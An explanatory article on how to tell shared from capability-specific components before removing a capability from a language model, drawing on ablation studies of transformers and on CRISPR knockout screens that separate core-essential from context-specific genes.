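# Telling shared components from capability-specific ones before removing a capability from a language model

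## What shared and capability-specific components are

Capability removal is the attempt to make a trained language model lose one ability and keep the others. For example, a developer may want a model that can no longer help somebody grow a dangerous virus but can still explain school biology, write code and translate. Many of the methods for this are called *machine unlearning*. They often fail because overwriting or switching off the parts of the model that seem to hold the unwanted ability also weakens abilities the developer meant to keep. This unintended loss is called *collateral damage*.

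Interpretability researchers had long suspected that much of this damage comes from parts that serve several abilities at once. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small language models on English Wikipedia, using a method that separated biology from other subjects to a different degree in each model. Then they applied three standard unlearning methods to every model to make it forget biology, and measured how much its predictions on unrelated articles worsened. At an equal amount of forgetting, predictions from the models with the best-separated biology worsened about a quarter as much as the most entangled model's under two of the methods. Under the third, they worsened roughly three quarters as much, and the error bars overlap. Wybitul and colleagues point out that the special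 training may have changed other properties of the models too, but all six models had the same training text and unlearning methods.

Before removing a capability (the target capability) from a language model, a developer would benefit from knowing which parts the model's other capabilities need. A *shared component* is a part that many unrelated tasks need. A *capability-specific component* is a part whose loss harms the target capability much more than it harms other tasks. Both definitions depend on what gets worse when the part is switched off.

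### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that much later work uses. In their account the vector at each token position is a running total, the *residual stream*. A layer never replaces the stream. It takes the stream as input, computes something and adds the result back. After $L$ layers the stream at one position is

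$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h a_{l,h} + m_l\Big),$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of that layer's MLP block.

An *attention head* collects information from the vectors of other tokens and adds it to the stream at the current position. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel. An *MLP block* (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It contains thousands of *neurons*, each of which computes a single number from the incoming vector, and the block's output is a weighted sum over the neurons. The *weights* are the numbers that training sets in all these computations.

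Researchers often add a unit of their own, called a *feature*. To find features, they train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, on the language model's internal activity. The autoencoder rewrites each activity vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and in good cases it is active only on one recognisable kind of text.

*Component* means any part that an experimenter can switch off separately, whatever its size. In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) count a single neuron, an attention head and an entire layer as components. The choice of size greatly affects how many components there are to test. The five models that Li and Subramani (2026) compared in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

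Every component adds its output to the same sum, the residual stream, so it can influence any component in a later layer. This makes sharing easy but not inevitable, because heads can also add their outputs along separate directions of the stream without affecting each other.

A *circuit* is a set of components that together produce a given behaviour. Researchers found one of the first almost completely worked-out circuits in the small model GPT-2. It completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. *Ablation* is the basic test of whether a component belongs to a circuit. The experimenter switches the component off, or replaces its output with an uninformative value such as its average over many texts, and looks at what changes. In the formula above, that means setting one term to zero or to a constant. *In-context Learning and Induction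 Heads* (2022) describes ablating heads one after another as "loosely similar to a genetic 'knockout' experiment". An experimenter can ablate a head by removing its whole contribution, or by removing everything except its influence on where later heads attend.

### Why damage to the target is a poor guide

The obvious way to find the components behind a capability is to ablate each one in turn and rank them by how much accuracy on the target capability drops. Suppose a developer wants to remove chemistry and keep arithmetic. The invented figures below show the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

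| Component ablated | Loss on chemistry | Loss on arithmetic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early MLP block | 61 | 58 | 3 |
| Head A | 34 | 30 | 4 |
| Head B | 22 | 1 | 21 |
| Head C | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Head B is the only one of these components that is largely specific to chemistry, but it ranks third in the chemistry column. A developer who looks only at that column would remove the two components ranked above it, the MLP block and head A, and badly damage the model's arithmetic.

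Ranking components by how much ablating them damages the target capability will often put shared components at the top. Suppose the damage to the target is $d(c) = g(c) + s(c)$, where $g(c)$ is the harm that ablating component $c$ does to any task and $s(c)$ is the extra harm to the target. (Real damage may not be additive.) If $g$ varies much more from component to component than $s$ does, the highest-ranked components will mostly be those with a large $g$. This general harm can be enormous. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that altering a handful of neurons can cripple a model's language abilities altogether, and a model that can't produce a sentence will also fail at chemistry. Measuring $g$ requires testing the ablated model on a second task.

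Li and Subramani found this problem in real models. For each of six tasks, including addition and school science questions, they identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most, which form the task's circuit, and ablated them together. For most tasks, this lowered accuracy more than ablating a *matched random control*, a random set with the same number and types of components. Researchers usually take this as evidence that a circuit is real. But ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy by about as much. Comparing with random components couldn't reveal this, because it tests only whether the chosen components matter for something. When the circuits were made of individual neurons, ablating a task's own circuit generally lowered accuracy far more than ablating another task's.

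### One unit, several functions

That difference may arise partly because neurons are often *polysemantic*, meaning that a single neuron responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. The best-known explanation is *superposition*, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied in small artificial networks. If a network represents $m$ features with $d$ neurons, and $m$ is larger than $d$, the features cannot each have their own neuron. Instead, they lie along directions that involve several neurons, and each neuron helps represent several features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove it, and methods like the sparse autoencoder can find interpretable features even without superposition.

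The same mixing occurs in the connections between units. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* estimates how removing individual connections from a one-layer transformer would change the quality of its predictions. A single connection typically improved predictions on some tokens and worsened them on others.

Two capabilities can share a unit without sharing a computation. Chemistry and arithmetic might both need a head that copies a number out of the question, in which case they share a computation and no finer cut will separate them. Or one neuron might take part in both a chemistry feature and an unrelated arithmetic feature. Ablating the whole unit makes both tasks worse in either case. In the second case, the remedy would be to ablate smaller or better-chosen units. Many features do respond to a narrower range of text than neurons do, but it is less clear that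 ablating features removes a capability more cleanly. In a preliminary test on one model, Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as task-specific as circuits of neurons.

### The correspondence with genetics

Geneticists have studied a similar problem on a much larger scale. A gene *knockout* disables one gene to show what the cell needs it for, and a *knockout screen* does this for many genes, one at a time. A gene is *essential* if cells cannot survive or grow properly without it. *CEN-tools* (Sharma, Dincer and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes *core-essential* genes, which nearly every cell type needs for basic housekeeping, from the many genes that are essential only in certain cell types or conditions. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) dictionary defines *synthetic lethality* as the case where mutations in two genes together kill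 the cell although neither mutation does so alone.

| Genetics | Language model |
|---|---|
| Gene | Component |
| Knockout | Ablation |
| Cell line (a laboratory population of one cell type) | Task |
| Viability of the cell | General performance |
| Core-essential gene | Shared component |
| Context-specific essential gene | Capability-specific component |
| Double knockout | Joint ablation of two components |

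The third row fits least well. Cell lines differ in their genes, so the same knockout occurs in a different genetic background in each, while tasks differ only in the text given to the same model. A task is closer to a growth condition, such as a change of nutrients.

The last row matters because some components are *backup components*, which have little effect in the intact model but a large one once another component is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) documents attention heads of this kind in the GPT-2 name-completion circuit.

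### Genetic procedures on language models

The full procedure would be to screen all the components of one language model on many tasks, sort them into shared and specific, and then test pairs. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this, though several groups have done parts of it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran the closest equivalent to a genetic screen in *Mutagenesis screen to map the functions of parameters of Large Language Models*. They divided the weight matrices of two 32-layer models, Llama2-7b and Zephyr, into squares of 64 by 64 weights and altered one square at a time. After each change, they compared the model's output with the original's on small programming requests, three short descriptions (one of the fruit fly's life cycle) and 21 multiple-choice questions on international law. Most changes that had any effect had a very weak one, such as changing one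 of the 21 answers. But 421 changes in Llama2-7b and 922 in Zephyr badly damaged both the fruit-fly description and the law answers. These were concentrated in 21 and 14 matrices respectively, out of 224 in each model. Other changes damaged some tasks and not others. In one matrix near the end of Zephyr, changes to certain columns spoiled all three descriptions, but no change in that matrix altered any law answer.

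This looks much like core and context-specific genes, but the comparison calls for caution because setting a square to zero, the alteration closest to a knockout, rarely had any effect. The results come from filling squares with the largest or smallest value in the matrix, and such extreme values can disrupt a computation that did not need the original weights. The selective effects may also partly reflect the tests, since a multiple-choice answer is one letter, while a description has many words and so many more chances for error. Hu and colleagues did not alter squares in pairs.

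*Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) includes tests of ablating components in pairs. The researchers looked for rows of MLP weights with unusually strong activity in 22 models, 16 trained on text and six on DNA, and ablated one such row per model along with control rows. In two models they then ablated rows together and measured *epistasis*, a term from genetics for the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. In DNABERT-2, a DNA model, ablating two rows separately raised the model's prediction error (its *loss*) by 0.02 and 0.006, while ablating them together raised it by 2.04, which is close to synthetic lethality. A pair in SmolLM2-1.7B, a language model, behaved in the opposite way. Ablating one row did almost no harm by itself, and it cancelled almost all of the severe damage from ablating the other. The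 researchers present these pairs as examples from single models and do not claim that other models have them. They also measured each model only on its own training objective, not on a range of tasks, so the results don't show which rows are shared and which are capability-specific.

Other work borrows methods from neighbouring sciences. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on neurology, reports knocking out each attention head individually in several models. In the older models, many heads had no effect when knocked out. In the newer Qwen3.5-2B, on one task, this was true of only one head in 336. A head whose removal changes nothing may be unused or may have a backup, and single knockouts can't distinguish the two cases. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) groups the parts of a tiny two-layer model by how they respond to patterns in text, and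 likens this to how biologists find genes that are active together. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses single and joint lesions on an artificial system of 24 parts, built to include critical parts, redundant pairs and pairs that work only together. Because the design is known, the experimenters can check their findings against it, which they can't do with a trained language model.

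### Where the analogy is weak

Unlike genes, which begin and end at definite places on the chromosome, a model's units are mostly not discrete. Heads and neurons have clear boundaries in the program code, but a computation can spread over many of them or take up a fraction of one. The residual stream lacks even these boundaries. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate all its directions, adjust the matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The mutagenesis screen divided weights into 64 by 64 squares to save computing time, and nothing suggests that functions line up with those squares. A finding that a component is shared therefore holds for a particular way of dividing the model.

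Death after losing a gene is also a clearer outcome than the damage from removing part of a model. When Tzanakakis and colleagues ablated single rows, the effects ranged from a slight improvement in loss to an increase of almost 700 per cent. Researchers have to decide how much worse a model must get, and on which tasks, before they count a component as needed. The difference from biology is one of degree, because geneticists also measure slowed growth, but "lethal" has no natural meaning for a model that still answers half its questions.

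Finally, a cell does not recover a deleted gene, but anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, and the remaining components may then take over the function of the ablated ones. An ablation therefore shows what the model currently depends on, not what it could relearn. Further training may bring back the capability that the developer removed, but it can also repair collateral damage. Two of the three unlearning methods that Wybitul and colleagues tested already train on the text to be kept while they remove the rest.

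## How genetic screens tell core genes from context-specific ones

A single knockout screen shows which genes one population of cells needs under one set of conditions, so geneticists have to compare many screens to tell whether a gene is core-essential or context-specific. Every screen also misses some genes and wrongly identifies others, so the comparison is only as reliable as the estimates of these error rates.

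### Running a pooled screen

Most current screens use CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place. A short molecule called a *guide RNA* leads an enzyme called Cas9 to the matching DNA sequence, which the enzyme cuts. The cell repairs the break but often adds or loses a few letters, which usually disables the gene. In a *pooled* screen, researchers treat one large population of cells with guides against thousands of genes, in a way that disables only one gene in most cells.

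Hart, Tong and colleagues (2017) describe a typical screen in *Evaluation and Design of Genome-Wide CRISPR/SpCas9 Knockout Screens*. Their library held 71,090 guides, usually four for each of 18,053 genes. They packed the guides into viruses and infected 50 million human cells with about 0.3 viruses per cell. If viruses land at random, roughly three quarters of the cells receive none, and about 86 per cent of the infected cells receive exactly one. After removing the uninfected cells, the researchers had around 200 cells for each guide. They split these into three replicates and let them grow for 18 days, or about 15 doublings.

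The virus inserts the guide's sequence into the cell's DNA, so the guide also works as a label. Researchers sequence DNA from the whole population at the start and the end to measure how common each guide is. They express the change as a *log2 fold change*, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the guide's final share to its starting share. If cells without a certain gene double 12 times while the others double 15 times, the share of the guide against that gene falls to an eighth of its starting value, a log2 fold change of −3. A guide against a gene that the cells don't need keeps its share.

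Letting cells grow for longer in a screen helps reveal genes whose loss slows growth only slightly. Hart and Moffat (2016) compared early and late samples from the same screens in *BAGEL*. Some genes involved in oxidative phosphorylation, the cell's main way of using oxygen to produce energy, were identified as essential only in the late samples.

### From dropout to a Bayes factor

Dropout alone is hard to interpret because some guides hardly work. Hart and Moffat found that many guides against genes known to be essential did not drop out noticeably. To account for this, BAGEL (Bayesian Analysis of Gene Essentiality) compares each gene's guides with guides against two *reference sets*, genes that cells are known to need and genes they very probably don't.

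The reference sets come from Hart, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring error rates in genomic perturbation screens*. For the essential set, they looked for genes whose loss held back growth in many cell lines and which human tissues express at a steady level. Nobody can prove that a gene is unnecessary in all circumstances, so for the nonessential set they chose 927 genes that are almost silent in nearly all the tissues and cell lines they checked, reasoning that a cell is unlikely to need a gene it doesn't use. In a commentary published alongside, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Evers, Bernards and Beijersbergen (2014) welcomed the lists but wrote that whether they were really gold standards "remains to be determined".

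From the reference genes, BAGEL estimates two curves: how fold changes are distributed for guides against essential genes, and how they are distributed for guides against nonessential ones. For every other gene it then calculates which curve fits the gene's guides better. The result is a *Bayes factor*, the probability of the data if the gene is essential divided by their probability if it isn't. In logarithms, the guides simply add up:

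$$\log_2 BF_g = \sum_i \Big(\log_2 P(fc_i \mid \text{essential}) - \log_2 P(fc_i \mid \text{nonessential})\Big),$$

where $fc_i$ is the fold change of the $i$-th guide against gene $g$. The figures below are invented.

| Guide | Log2 fold change | Height of essential curve | Height of nonessential curve | Log2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 2 | −1.6 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2 |
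| 3 | −0.1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −2 |
| 4 | −2.4 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 3 |

The total is 7, which is strong evidence that the gene is essential, even though guide 3 barely dropped out. That guide lowers the total by only two points because guides against reference essential genes sometimes fail too. BAGEL also limits how much any one guide can contribute.

The same reference genes can serve as a test, provided that BAGEL doesn't score a gene using curves based partly on that gene's own data. Hart and Moffat therefore repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random samples of the reference genes, each time scoring only genes outside the sample. This gives the screen's *recall*, the proportion of reference essential genes that it detects, and its *false discovery rate*, the proportion of its hits that are wrong. On screens of four leukaemia and lymphoma cell lines, BAGEL found an average of 2,272 essential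 genes at a false discovery rate of 5 per cent. MAGeCK, a method that tests only whether guides drop out more than expected by chance, found 1,571 at 10 per cent.

A Bayes factor is not yet a probability. One also needs the *prior*, the proportion of genes that one would expect to be essential before seeing the data. Hart and colleagues put it at 10 per cent in 2017, on the basis of earlier screens. On the logarithmic scale the prior is just another term:

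$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{essential} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{nonessential} \mid \text{data})} = \log_2 BF + \log_2\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx \log_2 BF - 3.$$

At a log2 Bayes factor of 3, the two terms cancel and the gene is about as likely to be essential as not. At a log2 Bayes factor of 6, the odds are about $2^3$, or eight to one, a probability that Hart and colleagues round to 90 per cent. (Without rounding the prior term, the probabilities at 3 and 6 are 47 and 88 per cent.) A log2 Bayes factor of 10 gives about 99 per cent. From here on, "score" means the log2 Bayes factor unless the text names another scale.

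### Rules for sorting genes

In 2017, Hart and colleagues identified 684 core-essential genes by reanalysing screens from three research groups. They started with 17 screens, dropped two for poor performance, kept three back for later checks and used the remaining 12. A gene qualified as core-essential if at least seven cell lines had usable data for it, meaning at least three guides each, and if it scored 6 or more in at least 85 per cent of those lines. Most genes had data from either seven or 12 lines, so most had to pass in six of seven or 11 of 12. The rule allows one failure in these cases because a screen can miss a gene that the cells need.

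The largest collection of screens today is the Cancer Dependency Map, or DepMap, led by the Broad Institute. Its first release of 2026 covers 1,208 cell lines and 18,531 genes, according to *An Endothelial Address for the Sphingosine 1-Phosphate Axis* (2026), a cancer study that uses it. DepMap has its own definition of a *common essential* gene, based on ranking all the genes in each cell line by how much losing them harms the line. A gene qualifies if it still ranks high in a line that is less dependent on it than about 90 per cent of lines are.

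This definition depends more on how consistently cell lines need a gene than on how strongly they need it, which leads to some odd results. In the DepMap forum thread *Essential and selective classifications vs scores*, a researcher posting as pfalnes asked why the gene METTL14 had no label although 767 of 1,095 cell lines depended on it. A member of the DepMap team replied that the gene was a weak dependency on the edge of the class, and that it was common essential in an internal version of the data.

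DepMap's other main label, *strongly selective*, is for genes that a minority of cell lines need much more than the rest do. Such a gene's scores have a long tail on one side, which DepMap measures by comparing how well a skewed and a normal distribution fit them. According to another forum thread, *Some measure of # of selective genes*, a gene is strongly selective if the test statistic from this comparison is above 100. *A dependency map enhanced with next-generation 3D cancer models* (Neiswender, Maffa and colleagues, 2026) uses five classes: non-dependency, weakly selective, strongly selective, high variance and pan-dependency.

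Other researchers set their own cutoffs on the same data. *COPG1 Is a Selectively Essential Regulator of Cancer Progression and Chemoresistance* (2026) classes a gene as common if at least 90 per cent of cell lines depend on it, and as selective if fewer do. *CancerOmicsStudio (CoS)* (2026) classes a gene as essential across cancers if at least half the lines depend on it. METTL14, which 70 per cent of lines depend on, would probably be selective under the 90 per cent rule and essential across cancers under the 50 per cent rule, while DepMap gave it neither label.

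### Finding genes that only some cells need

Essentiality is a matter of degree and depends on conditions, so no cutoff can fully separate core genes from context-specific ones. Losing a gene may kill a cell, stop it dividing or slow its growth slightly. Dede and Hart (2023), in *Recovering false negatives in CRISPR fitness screens with JLOE*, note that yeast needs only 17 per cent of its genes to grow in a rich medium. But 97 per cent of yeast genes affect growth in at least one of a wide range of conditions. Genetic background also matters. *Genetic Background and Gene Essentiality* (2025) reports that 45 of 175 tested worm genes were essential in at least one of three wild strains, although earlier work had classed all 175 as nonessential.

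Genes count as core only for the kinds of cell that researchers have screened, and nearly all of these are dividing cells. *Comparative CRISPRi screens reveal a human stem cell dependence on mRNA translation-coupled quality control* (2025) reports screens that silenced 262 genes instead of cutting them. DepMap lists 151 of these genes as common essential, and 150 of those were also hits in dividing cells. But human stem cells needed 200 of the 262, a kidney-derived cell line needed 176, and neurons needed only 118 to survive.

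To find context-specific genes, researchers divide a panel of cell lines by a property, such as tissue of origin or a mutation, and test whether losing a gene harms one group more than the other. The sphingosine study tested 155 genes against 24 tissues, a total of 3,720 comparisons. About 186 of these would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, so the study corrected for the number of tests and also required a minimum difference in effect. Six gene–tissue pairs, involving four genes, met both criteria.

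A trait that separates the cells that need a gene from those that don't may not be the reason they need it. Cells that need the gene BRAF also tend to need another gene, SOX10. Sharma and colleagues traced this link to skin cells, which SOX10 helps give their identity, rather than to BRAF mutations. The more strongly skin cells express SOX10, the more they need it, whatever their BRAF status.

Genes that only one tissue needs are rare. Dede and Hart analysed DepMap screens of 18 tissue types and found 992 genes that all of them needed (954 in the paper's methods section). Each tissue also needed another 300 to 600 genes, but most of these were also important in several other tissues. The number unique to one tissue ranged from three, in the central nervous system, to 41, in blood and lymphoid tissue. A "context-specific" gene is therefore usually one that matters in several contexts, though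 not in all of them.

Comparing cell lines mixes up differences in genes with differences in how laboratories grow the cells. Neiswender and colleagues examined two growing conditions separately by testing 250 genes in seven cancer models, with the cells grown either flat on plastic or in domes of gel, and either with or without serum. The growth format significantly changed the importance of seven genes, including three for proteins that attach cells to their surroundings. The medium significantly changed the importance of eight, including SQLE, which cells use to make cholesterol. The SQLE result makes sense because the serum-free medium contains no cholesterol.

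### How stable the core list is

The 2017 list of 684 core genes replaced an earlier list of 360 and kept only 183 of its genes. The earlier list came from RNA interference, a technique that weakens a gene by destroying the messages cells make from it, and that often affects other genes too. Some of the 177 rejected genes are probably essential. More than 20 of them code for parts of the ribosome, which builds the cell's proteins, and CRISPR libraries cover these genes badly because it is hard to design a guide that matches only one of them. However, 131 of the rejected genes had usable data in all 12 CRISPR screens. Of these, 26 were never hits and 24 were hits in only one to three screens, so many of these 50 may have been false positives. The other 81 were hits in four to ten screens, which is too many to dismiss them as false positives but too few to count them as core.

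Newer lists built from CRISPR data alone still disagree. Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to data from two large projects, DepMap and the Sanger Institute's Project Score, and got lists of 942 and 650 core genes, with 519 genes in common. Several genes were essential in nearly all cell lines in one project and almost none in the other, probably because one project's guide RNAs for those genes didn't work. Dede and Hart compared their list of 992 genes with the 2017 list and a Sanger Institute list of 548, and found only 314 genes on all three.

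Differences in procedure explain part of the disagreement. The 2017 list has many extra genes for the cell's energy supply, whose loss takes longest to show an effect. Dede and Hart suspect that the Sanger list lacks these genes because its screens ran for 14 days, against 21 in DepMap. Variation in how well a library represents its guides also biases gene scores, according to *Variation in guide RNA library representation results in gene effect score bias* (2026).

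Screening a new type of culture can reveal essential genes that ordinary cell lines don't. In *A tumour-derived organoid biobank maps cancer gene dependencies*, Herranz-Ors, Bhosle and colleagues (2026) screened 162 organoids, small three-dimensional cultures grown from patients' tumours, and found some essential genes specific to organoids.

### Designing a reliable screen

Researchers can use reference sets to measure the quality of every screen, but the controls must resemble the real test. A library can include guides that match nothing in the genome, or guides that cut nonessential genes. Hart and colleagues found in 2017 that these two kinds of control gave significantly different results, apparently because any cut slows a cell's growth a little, whichever gene it hits. Guides against nonessential genes are therefore the better baseline, because they reproduce every effect of a cut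 except the loss of a gene that matters. The reference sets should also come from data other than the screen they are used to judge. DepMap scales its scores with previously published lists, and *Common essentials*, a third forum thread, explains that this is why a gene may carry the common essential label but be absent from the reference file. *Bioinformatics approaches to analyzing CRISPR screen data* (2022) notes that BAGEL can't work without such lists, and a new kind of experiment has none. To use BAGEL on a language model, researchers would first have to establish reference sets of components.

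Using several guides per gene protects against guides that don't work and guides that cut in the wrong place. Hart and colleagues reanalysed ten-guide screens with random subsets of two to seven guides per gene to find out how many are enough. Four guides captured most of the benefit, and each additional guide added less than 5 per cent more hits.

Repeating the whole screen helps for a similar reason, and again the benefit shrinks quickly. In the same study, a second replicate raised the number of hits by 9 to 14 per cent and a third by less than 5 per cent. Replicates also can't replace screens in new contexts. *Dual-line Genome-scale CRISPR Screening Enables Robust Target Gene Discovery* (2026) reports screens of two cell lines from the same species of fruit fly. Replicates within each line agreed closely, but the screens found 281 essential genes in one line and 269 in the other, with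 only 85 in common. Repeated screens of one line would have produced a reproducible list without showing that most of its genes were missing from the other line's list.

Screening many contexts also lets researchers estimate the error rate. Dede and Hart counted how many new essential genes turned up as they added screens of the same tissue. The number levelled off after about eight screens, so they treated any gene that first appeared in the next eight as a false positive. Some of these genes must be truly essential, so the resulting error rate is an upper limit. In bowel cancer, a gene that was a hit in only one of eight screens had a 38 per cent chance of being a false positive, compared with less than 3 per cent for genes that were hits in at least three.

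Missed genes are the larger problem. Dede and Hart estimated from how hits accumulated that a cell needs about 1,600 genes, but an average screen found 1,287 at a strict threshold of 10. They concluded that a typical screen misses about 20 per cent of these genes. That figure counts all the hits as genuine. If 9.5 per cent are false, as their model assumes, the screen misses about 27 per cent.

Misses on this scale help explain why core lists are unstable. If every screen independently missed one essential gene in five, a gene that all cells need would have only about a 27 per cent chance of scoring as essential in at least 11 of 12 screens. The 2017 rule used a lower threshold, and misses are more common among genes that cells express at moderate levels. Still, a strict rule applied to imperfect screens will leave out many genes that belong on the list.

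Dede and Hart's remedy, JLOE, adjusts a gene's prior using its results in other screens. A gene starts with the usual prior of −3, and its prior and score must add up to at least 7 for it to count as essential. Once it has passed in five screens of the same tissue, it is very unlikely to be a false positive, and its prior rises to 8.4. A score of 4 in the sixth screen would then pass, though it would have failed with the original prior. JLOE recovered many genes and added far fewer false positives than lowering the threshold did. But with a prior of 8.4, even a score of −1, slight evidence against the gene being essential, would pass, so JLOE may misclassify some genes that only certain cell lines need as genes that all of them need. Dede and Hart's check wouldn't reveal this error, because it counted a hit as a false positive only if the cells barely expressed the gene.

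Single-knockout screens can miss a gene that has a working duplicate, no matter how many screens researchers run. For example, COPS7A and COPS7B make interchangeable parts of a protein complex that cells need, so neither gene was a hit in any of DepMap's bowel cancer screens. Researchers have to knock out both genes together to find that cells need at least one of them.

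## Designing an ablation screen for a language model

An ablation screen disables each component in turn and records how much worse the model does on every task in a panel. The hard part is choosing what to disable, what to put in its place and what to compare the damage with, because each choice can change which components look important. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models that Li and Subramani studied, has 28 layers, each with 24 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks.

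### Choosing the unit

The screen needs 700 ablations if the units are heads and MLP blocks, and 229,376 if they are MLP neurons. Large units also behave more consistently from one prompt to the next. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of every task. Heads and blocks that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6 per cent of an example's circuit, compared with 3.9 per cent for neurons. A neuron that matters for one addition problem may therefore not matter for the next, so a screen needs many prompts to detect it.

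Large units mix functions. Each MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons, so finding that the whole block is shared is little evidence about any one of them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with large units and then moving to smaller ones. This doesn't always narrow an effect to a few parts. In one model described in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), removing the leftover heads in the first 20 layers together had a clear effect, but their contribution was the sum of about 600 effects of a few thousandths each.

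The code must also ablate the unit the experimenter intends. An attention block joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by a matrix that mixes them. Zeroing a head-sized slice after this step removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The wrong and right methods gave almost uncorrelated effects (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

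### Choosing a replacement value

A component always passes some output to later layers, so ablating it means replacing that output with another value. *Zero ablation* replaces it with zero, *mean ablation* with the component's average output over many prompts, and *resample ablation* with the component's output on another, randomly chosen prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

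Li and Janson point out that any substitution can do harm in two ways. It deletes what the component had worked out about the prompt, which is the loss that the experimenter wants to measure. It may also feed later layers misleading information, which they call *spoofing*. For example, a resampled value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, and a zero may be a value that later layers never met in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, which substitutes the constant that does the least damage:

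$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_c(x,a),\, M(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M_c(x,a)$ is its prediction when component $c$ always outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement does the average of the damage done by many constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest value. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

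On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 17.7 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation.

GPT-2 may be an unusually bad case, however. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under zero and mean ablation in seven models. The correlation between the two methods was 0.988 to 0.999 in five of the models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations are close to zero in the five models, so both methods substitute nearly the same value, but in GPT-2 the averages are often further from zero. Li and Subramani found a correlation of 0.97 between the two methods when they ablated circuits of heads and MLP blocks in newer models. For individual weights, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*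 (2026) reports that replacing them with their matrix's mean gives nearly the same result as setting them to zero.

The choice of replacement value matters more when an experimenter keeps a few components and ablates all the others than when the experimenter ablates only those few. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), changing the value moved the test result by thirty points in the first case and seven in the second. A screen that ablates one component at a time is closer to the second case.

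Optimal ablation also takes a lot of compute, because it fits a constant to each component by gradient descent. Fitting constants separately for six tasks would require 4,200 of them for 700 components, and each component's ablation would differ from task to task. Mean ablation has a similar problem if the average is taken over each task's own prompts. If a head writes the same signal on every chemistry prompt, replacing its output with its average over those prompts leaves the signal in place. For a removal screen, it is safer to average over a broad mixture of text and use that average for every task, with zero ablation as a check.

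Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer *activation patching* with paired prompts, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on a similar prompt that has a different answer. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that track the person, but not those that prepare the model to name a country. This precision is useful for explaining a circuit but is a drawback in a screen for shared components, because patching misses components that both prompts use in the same way.

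### Building the task panel

The panel should contain the target capability, its close relatives, unrelated tasks and plain text. If the target is chemistry, it might look like this:

| Part of the panel | Examples | What damage there suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Chemistry questions in several formats | The component helps with chemistry |
| Close relatives | Physics, biology, arithmetic | It serves science or calculation more broadly |
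| Unrelated tasks | Translation, name completion, writing code | It is shared |
| Plain text | Predicting the next token in novels and news | It supports language in general |

Capabilities closely related to the one being removed are the hardest test of whether a component is specific to it. A developer removing chemistry is most likely to damage biology, and a component may be essential for biology even if ablating it leaves translation intact.

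Bair, Xu and colleagues used a panel of roughly this kind in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). They used 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to find attention heads for mathematics, then tested the ablated models on the full set, a separate arithmetic test and four general benchmarks. For programming, they also found heads with one dataset and tested them on a second. Across the capabilities they studied, removing as few as five heads lowered scores on the target capability by up to 60 per cent, with little effect on unrelated tasks. They ablated only attention heads, whereas most of the shared components Li and Subramani identified in Llama-3.2-3B were MLP blocks.

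Testing each capability in several formats prevents a common confusion between a capability and the format used to test it. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a few heads drastically lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but left scores on other tests of knowledge intact, so the knowledge can't be in those heads. If a panel tested chemistry by multiple choice and everything else by free answers, heads that help to pick an answer letter would look specific to chemistry.

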